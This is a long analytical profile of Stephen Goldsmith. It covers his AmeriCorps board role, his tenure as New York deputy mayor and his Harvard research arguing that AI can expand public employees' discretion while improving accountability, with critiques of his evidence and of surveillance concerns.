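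In June 2003 the agency announced cuts that shocked the charities it funded. It approved only 54 of 487 applications in one grant competition, and some programs faced losing 80 percent of their members, according to Youth Today's *Inside the Fight to Save AmeriCorps* (2003). The Senate voted 71 to 21 for $100 million in emergency funds, but House Republican leaders blocked the money, and one of them said Congress should not reward mismanagement. A new law helped by letting the agency use estimates when setting money aside for awards, with a reserve in case the estimates were wrong. In July the agency funded about 20,000 more members.

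Goldsmith's board met in September to deal with the consequences. He told members that they had to show Congress accountability "at all levels" to win full funding for the next year, according to the Corporation for National and Community Service's *Minutes of the Board of Directors Meeting* (2003). Charities objected to draft rules that would have made them raise more of their own money. The board kept the existing rules for the time being and ordered a formal process for writing new ones. It also required the chief executive to consult it before making agency-wide pay adjustments or cash awards.

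The board later praised Goldsmith for strengthening oversight. The 2003 reforms partly support this, but the praise came from colleagues in a farewell resolution. The enrollment problem began before he arrived, but he had been chairman for about two years when the cuts came.

A second dispute arose in June 2009, when President Barack Obama removed the agency's inspector general, Gerald Walpin. Walpin had clashed with the agency over Sacramento Mayor Kevin Johnson's use of AmeriCorps grants. He had also just urged the agency to end grants to a City University of New York foundation and recover about $45 million. Goldsmith joined the board's chairman and another member in a statement saying they "strongly endorse" the removal, The NonProfit Times reported.

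The agency's acting head said that Walpin's comments to the press had raised questions about his objectivity, according to Youth Today's *New Documents Explain CNCS Firing* (2009). Republicans in Congress called the firing "reckless" in the House Oversight Committee's *The Firing of the Inspector General for the Corporation for National and Community Service* (2009), but Goldsmith, also a Republican, had sided with the Democratic president.

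### Deputy mayor for operations

Mayor Michael Bloomberg announced on April 30, 2010, that Goldsmith would become New York's deputy mayor for operations, and Goldsmith started on June 1. Bloomberg said he wanted someone who had actually reinvented government. Critics objected that Goldsmith had never lived in New York, according to Youth Today's *CNCS Chairman Takes NYC Post, Plans to Leave Board* (2010). Goldsmith told The Harvard Crimson that all cities face questions such as "how to pick up the trash in the best way."

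Under the City of New York's *Executive Order No. 142* (2010), which Bloomberg signed that December, Goldsmith supervised sanitation, buildings, environmental protection, finance, information technology and the city's administrative services. He also supervised 311, the phone and online service for reporting problems that are not emergencies. Police and fire reported directly to Bloomberg, though Goldsmith advised him on their management, and transportation came under another deputy mayor. News reports, however, often listed all three departments among Goldsmith's responsibilities. The order replaced one from 2008, so his duties may have been different in his first months.

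Goldsmith aimed to make city government cheaper and easier for residents and businesses to deal with, an agenda he called "NYC Simplicity". Most of the results below come from City Hall's own announcements, including the statement on his departure reprinted in WNYC's *Stephen Goldsmith, Deputy Mayor who Oversaw NYC DOT, Departs* (2011).

| Project | What it was meant to do | Position when he left |
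|---|---|---|
| Get It Done. Together. | Speed up building permits by combining approvals and extending office hours | Nearly 400 construction projects approved in a pilot |
| Business acceleration team | Give small businesses one place to apply and coordinate their inspections | Still being developed; the city was also simplifying restaurant licensing |
| 311 request map | Show residents' service requests on an online map | Launched in February 2011 |
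| Simplicity Idea Market | Collect city employees' suggestions online | In use by February 2011 |
| Change By Us NYC | Let residents propose local projects and form teams to carry them out | Launched in July 2011 |
| CityTime | Automate payroll and timekeeping | In use by nearly all the intended workforce |
| Shared services | Combine agencies' vehicles, real estate and information technology | Forecast to save $500 million by 2013 |

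Completing CityTime was probably Goldsmith's most solid achievement. He took over a troubled system, and most of the intended employees were using it by the time he left. The permit figure is harder to interpret because it counts approvals but does not show how long they took or how long similar projects had waited before. The $500 million was a forecast that City Hall published while praising Goldsmith as he was leaving.

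WNYC noted that the city scaled back some protected bike lanes and a separated busway on 34th Street while Goldsmith was in office, but added that this might have happened under any deputy mayor. His responsibility is even less clear because, under Bloomberg's order, the transportation department did not report to him by December 2010.

Goldsmith was also in charge of personnel policy, including civil service rules and union relations. According to City Limits, before he started the job he had promoted private trash collection in Memphis as a way to cut overhead rather than union jobs. Steve Fantauzzo, the former AFSCME leader in Indianapolis, thought Goldsmith could adapt to New York if he talked honestly with frontline workers about how to do the work better, but warned that this was "much easier to say than do".

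Goldsmith has also linked himself to New York's use of data analytics, which combines records from different agencies to find patterns and decide where to act. In 2026 he told Data-Smart City Solutions, his Harvard program, that "trying to advocate for a data analytics center" under Bloomberg was one of four times in his career when he had pushed for new technology. "Advocate" seems the right description, because he did not say that he founded the center and City Hall's long list of his achievements did not include one.

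### The blizzard and his resignation

A blizzard hit New York just after Christmas 2010, when both Bloomberg and Goldsmith were out of town. Snow stranded buses, and some streets went unplowed for days. Colvin (2011) wrote in *Deputy Mayor Stephen Goldsmith Steps Down* that Goldsmith was "widely blamed" for the city's response.

He was responsible for the plowing, since the sanitation department reported to him. He had less control over the rest of the response. Under the order Bloomberg had signed about two weeks earlier, the emergency management office reported directly to the mayor, and Goldsmith was only a liaison to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, the state agency that runs the buses. WNYC attributed the problem partly to his temperament, describing him as an "ideas man" who never settled easily into daily operations, unlike his predecessor, Edward Skyler. His successor, Caswell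 Holloway, had been Skyler's chief of staff.

On August 4, 2011, City Hall announced that Goldsmith was resigning to work in infrastructure finance. It did not disclose that police had arrested him days earlier after a domestic dispute, and critics later faulted Bloomberg for the omission. Prosecutors filed no charges, and in January 2012 a judge found Goldsmith "actually innocent".

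## What has he built and argued at Harvard?

At Harvard, Goldsmith founded a program that helps cities use data. He has argued for more than a decade that technology can let governments give their employees more freedom without losing control of them, and since 2024 he has based much of that argument on AI. Cities already use some of the tools he recommends. But part of his evidence comes from companies that sell such tools, and he and his co-author acknowledge that their main idea still needs testing.

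### Posts, projects and outside work

Goldsmith has been on the Kennedy School faculty since 2001. He has directed its Innovations in American Government program, which gives awards to inventive public projects. He held the Daniel Paul chair in government before his current Derek Bok chair.

In 2012, the year after he left New York, he founded Data-Smart City Solutions at the school's Ash Center, which studies democracy and government. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the mayor he had served, funded it, according to Data-Smart City Solutions. The MacArthur Foundation also supported the launch. The program moved to Harvard's Bloomberg Center for Cities when it opened in 2021. It publishes research and examples of cities that use data well, and brings officials together to compare experiences.

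Goldsmith runs several networks for this purpose. The Project on Municipal Innovation regularly gathers deputy mayors, chiefs of staff and other senior leaders from large US cities. The Civic Analytics Network links cities' chief data officers. According to Harvard Kennedy School, it set out to apply predictive analytics to poverty and economic opportunity. Another project looks for local environmental problems that cause illnesses such as childhood asthma and that a city could address through permits or inspections.

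The Responsive Cities Network helps ten cities use data and generative AI. The Knight Foundation is providing more than $3 million over three years, or about $100,000 per city per year if divided evenly. Fellows in Boulder, Philadelphia and San Jose test uses of AI such as chatbots for public inquiries and faster permits for small businesses. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Responsive Cities Network*, community groups will also get AI tools for analyzing city data so they can influence decisions.

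On his podcast, mayors and other practitioners explain what worked and what mistakes they made.

Harvard publishes a list of his recent outside activities, some of which may be unpaid. He consults for the mapping-software company Esri and for Evolv, Forward, Oncourse and Rubicon (acquired by Routeware). He sits on the boards of MGT, Democracy Works and Terminus Technology and on an advisory board at Athos, and one organization has reimbursed his travel. Harvard Kennedy School says its faculty do outside work to understand public problems better, and that it discloses this work because it can raise questions about perceived and potential conflicts of interest.

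### The books

Three of Goldsmith's eight books mark the main steps in his thinking. *The Twenty-First Century City* (1997), which he wrote as mayor, argued for managed competition. In *Governing by Network* (2004), he and William Eggers turned to services that public, private and nonprofit partners provide together. He recalled in Data-Smart City Solutions' *From Asphalt to Algorithms* that such a network can connect scattered services, but can scatter them further if no one integrates it. *The Responsive City* (2014), written with Susan Crawford, turned to the government's own staff. It developed the argument he had made to Congress in 2013 that better data lets governments trust employees' judgment more.

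The other books apply these ideas more widely. *Putting Faith in Neighborhoods* (2002) draws on his work with grassroots groups in Indianapolis. *The Power of Social Innovation* (2010), written with Gigi Georges and Tim Glynn Burke, is about how civic entrepreneurs spread new solutions. In *A New City O/S* (2017), he and Neil Kleiman proposed a more open and collaborative way of running a city. The two most recent, both written with Kate Markin Coleman, are *Collaborative Cities*, about using maps to coordinate groups that share a problem, and *Growing Fairly* (2022), about job training.

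### Can AI increase both discretion and accountability?

Goldsmith's argument about AI builds on the 2014 book and concerns discretion, a public employee's freedom to choose how to act in a particular case. He published an early version, *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), with Juncheng Yang, a Harvard doctoral candidate who studies "smart city" governance. Their journal article *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026) gives a fuller version.

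They start from an old conflict between discretion and oversight. Inspectors, social workers and police officers need discretion because they constantly face situations that the rules did not foresee. But the more their decisions vary, the harder it is for a supervisor or auditor to check them against one standard. Strict rules make checking easier but also stop employees from doing sensible things and can make them less willing to carry out a policy.

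Goldsmith and Yang think AI could ease this conflict by helping both employees and supervisors. It could do routine work and find relevant records, giving employees more time and information to use their judgment. It could also record decisions and flag unusual ones, so supervisors could check employees' work without requiring everyone to act the same way. The article's diagram shows the trade-off as a boundary that AI pushes outward, giving a city more discretion and more accountability. They call the result "accountable discretion".

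In *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability* (Vital City, 2026), Goldsmith gave examples from his New York years. A restaurant owner in Queens complained to him that health inspectors had fined him for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he made pizzas. With AI, Goldsmith suggests, the inspector would see that the kitchen was otherwise clean and give a warning. A traffic engineer could check pedestrian counts, crashes and the ages of nearby residents, then give older people longer to cross a wide street without waiting six months for a change to the manual. An official choosing a contractor could weigh past performance against the lowest bid.

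His account of supervision is less convincing. He says a supervisor should have a "coaching conversation" with an inspector who gives warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighborhoods. But an inspector who expects that conversation has a reason to stay close to the average, and may fine the pizza maker after all. The same comparison could also reveal fines that depend more on the owner's race than on the violation, which would be useful. Whether employees gain more discretion depends largely on how supervisors treat those who differ from their peers.

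The journal article applies the idea to three kinds of accountability and illustrates each with other researchers' work.

| Employees answer to | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Brazil's environmental police adopted GPS and digital dashboards, which let commanders follow officers' work | Officers may distrust tools that they see as a means of control |
| Their profession | Two Swedish municipalities automated routine steps in benefit cases, leaving caseworkers more time for clients | Staff may resist tools that seem to undermine their expertise |
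| Residents | Norwegian municipalities use a chatbot to answer questions, and staff study the anonymized logs to find common problems | People with weaker digital skills may have less influence |

Goldsmith and Yang call the article "primarily conceptual" and ask for experiments and fieldwork to test it. The Brazilian case shows closer oversight, but that is only half of what they need to show. The Swedish case comes closest to showing all of it, because decisions became more consistent while caseworkers kept the final say. But its software automated routine steps using structured data and was much simpler than the AI Goldsmith now recommends.

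They also describe failures. In Swiss employment offices, AI employability scores nudged caseworkers toward easier clients. Judges in Pennsylvania often ignored scores predicting reoffending because they did not understand how the tool worked. Elsewhere, legal professionals obscured data or stalled to avoid being monitored. Employees may also come to rely on AI too much, and even recent models that write out their reasoning remain hard to interpret.

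The article proposes five principles in response:

- Give all employees access to AI and training in it, whatever their technical background.
- Loosen civil service job descriptions and union work rules so that jobs can change.
- Audit the city's data, protect privacy and train staff to spot bias.
- Keep human judgment as the final authority, with ways to review and correct AI systems.
- Involve residents in overseeing how the city uses AI.

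Others doubt that records and reviews can do this much. Tech Policy Press published an argument that many troubling outcomes occur when a system works as designed, because its designers have already decided which goals and data matter. A supervisor who reviews individual cases may never see those choices. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) points out that digital systems don't necessarily keep the records accountability requires. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI systems often behave like indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral attitudes too uniform.

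Goldsmith accepts some of this. He told Harvard Kennedy School in 2026 that AI moves some authority into the design of technical systems, and that existing oversight is not fully equipped for it. He wants cities to assess the impact of algorithms, audit them continuously and let employees and residents challenge decisions. But he and Yang report in an article that these assessments often depend on companies cooperating voluntarily, and that public registers of algorithms often leave out high-stakes uses such as policing. These measures would have to be legally binding to answer the objection.

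Goldsmith argues that AI alone should never drive government decisions, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' summary of his September 2026 podcast interview. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* similarly warns that replacing civil servants with AI can obscure who is responsible and lead to mistakes in unusual cases.

### Listening to residents, with or without asking them

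Goldsmith also wants cities to use AI to find out what residents need. He said in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Rethinking Government in 2026* (2025) that officials have "lots of data and very little context", while residents know their neighborhoods well but have little access to the data. He thinks generative AI could combine the data with residents' knowledge, because people can use it to ask questions about city data in ordinary language.

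In *Next Level Responsiveness* (2026), Goldsmith and Christopher Swope, a writer and former journalist who specializes in cities, sort the ways a city can get feedback by how much effort they require of residents. High-burden feedback means attending a meeting or writing a letter. Low-burden feedback means a quick task, such as answering a poll or texting the city a photo of a pothole, which AI then identifies and locates. No-burden feedback requires nothing of residents, as when a camera on a city bus detects the pothole or software finds residents' complaints about it on social media.

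Their main example is Sugar Land, Texas, a Houston suburb of 120,000 people. Surveys there showed high satisfaction with every city service except public transportation. The city responded with subsidized vans that residents could book on demand, and satisfaction with transportation rose by 50 percent. When a new city council questioned the $10 million investment, the city manager quickly produced an analysis of residents' opinions showing that they still supported it.

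The investment was about $83 per resident. Goldsmith and Swope leave local officials to decide whether the improvement was worth the money, but they omit figures that would help. They do not report how many people rode the vans. They also do not give the starting level of satisfaction, and a 50 percent increase could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. They want cities to pay less attention to the number of potholes filled and more to residents' satisfaction with their roads, which is quite a change for Goldsmith, whose best evidence in Indianapolis was the cost of a ton of asphalt.

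The companies involved supplied much of the evidence. Sugar Land uses software from Zencity, which also analyzed residents' comments on the vans. Zencity's chief executive explains the benefits in the paper. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, about a tenth of the 60,000 residents belong to a survey panel run through another vendor, Polco. Weighting the answers can correct for age or neighborhood, but may not correct for whatever makes some people volunteer for surveys. Neither company is on Harvard's list of Goldsmith's outside work. He has separately stressed that it is important to benchmark the status quo, which would help a city check a vendor's claims.

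In an early column, Goldsmith praised What Works Cities, a Bloomberg Philanthropies effort to help cities use evidence, and noted that the foundation's support would help Harvard study the results. He later wrote about cameras mounted on vehicles in his column for Governing, a magazine about state and local government. His *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*, which Data-Smart City Solutions published in September 2026, describes two cities that use AI to find abandoned cars, tall weeds and damaged buildings. Cleveland put two cameras on a city car, which had surveyed about 158,000 properties by May. The city's technology chief said this would once have taken 40 officers six months. Dallas put its cameras on trucks that collect brush.

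Dallas's data chief, Brita Andercheck, recalled her team asking how the city would have enough officers to examine everything the cameras found. Goldsmith answers that most cases do not need an officer, since about 80 percent of owners fix a problem after a letter. Letters help, but if cameras found five times as many violations and one owner in five ignored the letter, the city would have as many unresolved cases as it once had violations.

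Cleveland officials look at the pictures before anyone inspects a property, so the AI does not issue penalties. Their review protects residents from some mistakes but does not settle whether the city should be collecting the pictures. Social media monitoring raises a similar question about consent. In Los Angeles, Zencity collects about 10 million posts, comments and other interactions a month. Someone who complains to friends online may not intend the complaint for city hall.

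Goldsmith has answered these worries in general terms. He told Harvard Kennedy School that residents need confidence that AI will not expand "unchecked surveillance". With Yang, he warned of "surveillance creep", in which a system that a city justifies as efficient is gradually used to watch people more. He and Yang called for encryption, anonymization and controlled access to data. But his paper with Swope recommends much wider data collection and sets no limit on how long a city may keep images or who may search them.

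### The Agentic City and the unions

Goldsmith's most ambitious proposal is the "Agentic City", which he and Oliver Wise of Johns Hopkins University introduced in Fast Company's *Local governments could deploy AI for good. Here's how*. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks, such as querying databases or routing a request, instead of only answering questions. Goldsmith and Wise acknowledged that many people expect AI to bring surveillance, "hollowed-out city halls" and biased, unaccountable bots. They are more optimistic and propose redesigning cities that still run on paper files, separate agencies and rigid hierarchy.

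For example, a family opening a restaurant in the Bronx would give its information once, in any language, and AI would send it to every office that needed it. An employee investigating complaints about rats could ask AI to search records of restaurant inspections, trash collection and street lighting for a likely cause. Both uses require agencies' systems to share data, so Goldsmith wants cities to adopt common standards, control their own data and remain able to change vendors.

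A related proposal, StatGPT, would give managers and frontline workers in city government AI tools to find problems themselves. Under programs such as New York's CompStat, senior officials use data to question managers at regular meetings. Goldsmith would start with a specific problem rather than general AI training. He would pick a question, such as why most potholes return to the same places each year, then prepare the data and train the person responsible for solving it.

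All of this depends on city workers, and Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Agentic City* says that such a city "does not replace workers". In *Union Members and Bots, Holding Hands* (November 2026), Goldsmith argued for a bargain with New York's unions. The city expects budget gaps totaling more than $23 billion between fiscal years 2028 and 2030, before paying for Mayor Zohran Mamdani's priorities, such as free buses. Goldsmith said the city could use AI to provide better services at lower cost instead of raising taxes or cutting services. He welcomed Mamdani's new committee on modernizing the civil service.

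He had already suggested what each side might offer. In Vital City in May, he said mayors should show unions that people would remain involved at every decision point. With Yang, he proposed more flexible job descriptions, along with training, trial projects and protection for job security. The savings are the hard part, because pay makes up much of the cost of city services. Unless the city saves elsewhere, it would have to leave posts empty as people retire or get more work from the same staff, and union leaders would reasonably want to know which.

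Vital City published a more cautious view on the same day. In *Between Hype and Reality*, Chu and Rouault (2026) argued that progress with AI is limited by the strength of the workers and operations that support it. Tiffany Chu was chief of staff to Boston's mayor, and Alicia Rouault was chief technology officer of the federal health department. They wrote that cities moved paper forms onto computers but treated each upgrade as a one-time project while their systems aged and their workforces shrank. More people than ever now lose critical services they still qualify for because they missed an administrative step.

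Goldsmith agrees with much of this. He has warned that unless cities fix their old, disconnected data systems, "faster answers will just be faster wrong answers", and has complained that governments never spend much on training. He told Harvard Kennedy School he worries that many governments treat AI as something to buy when they need to reorganize how they work. Any disagreement is about money, because New York would have to pay for much of the training, better data and new systems before it saw the savings he is promising.
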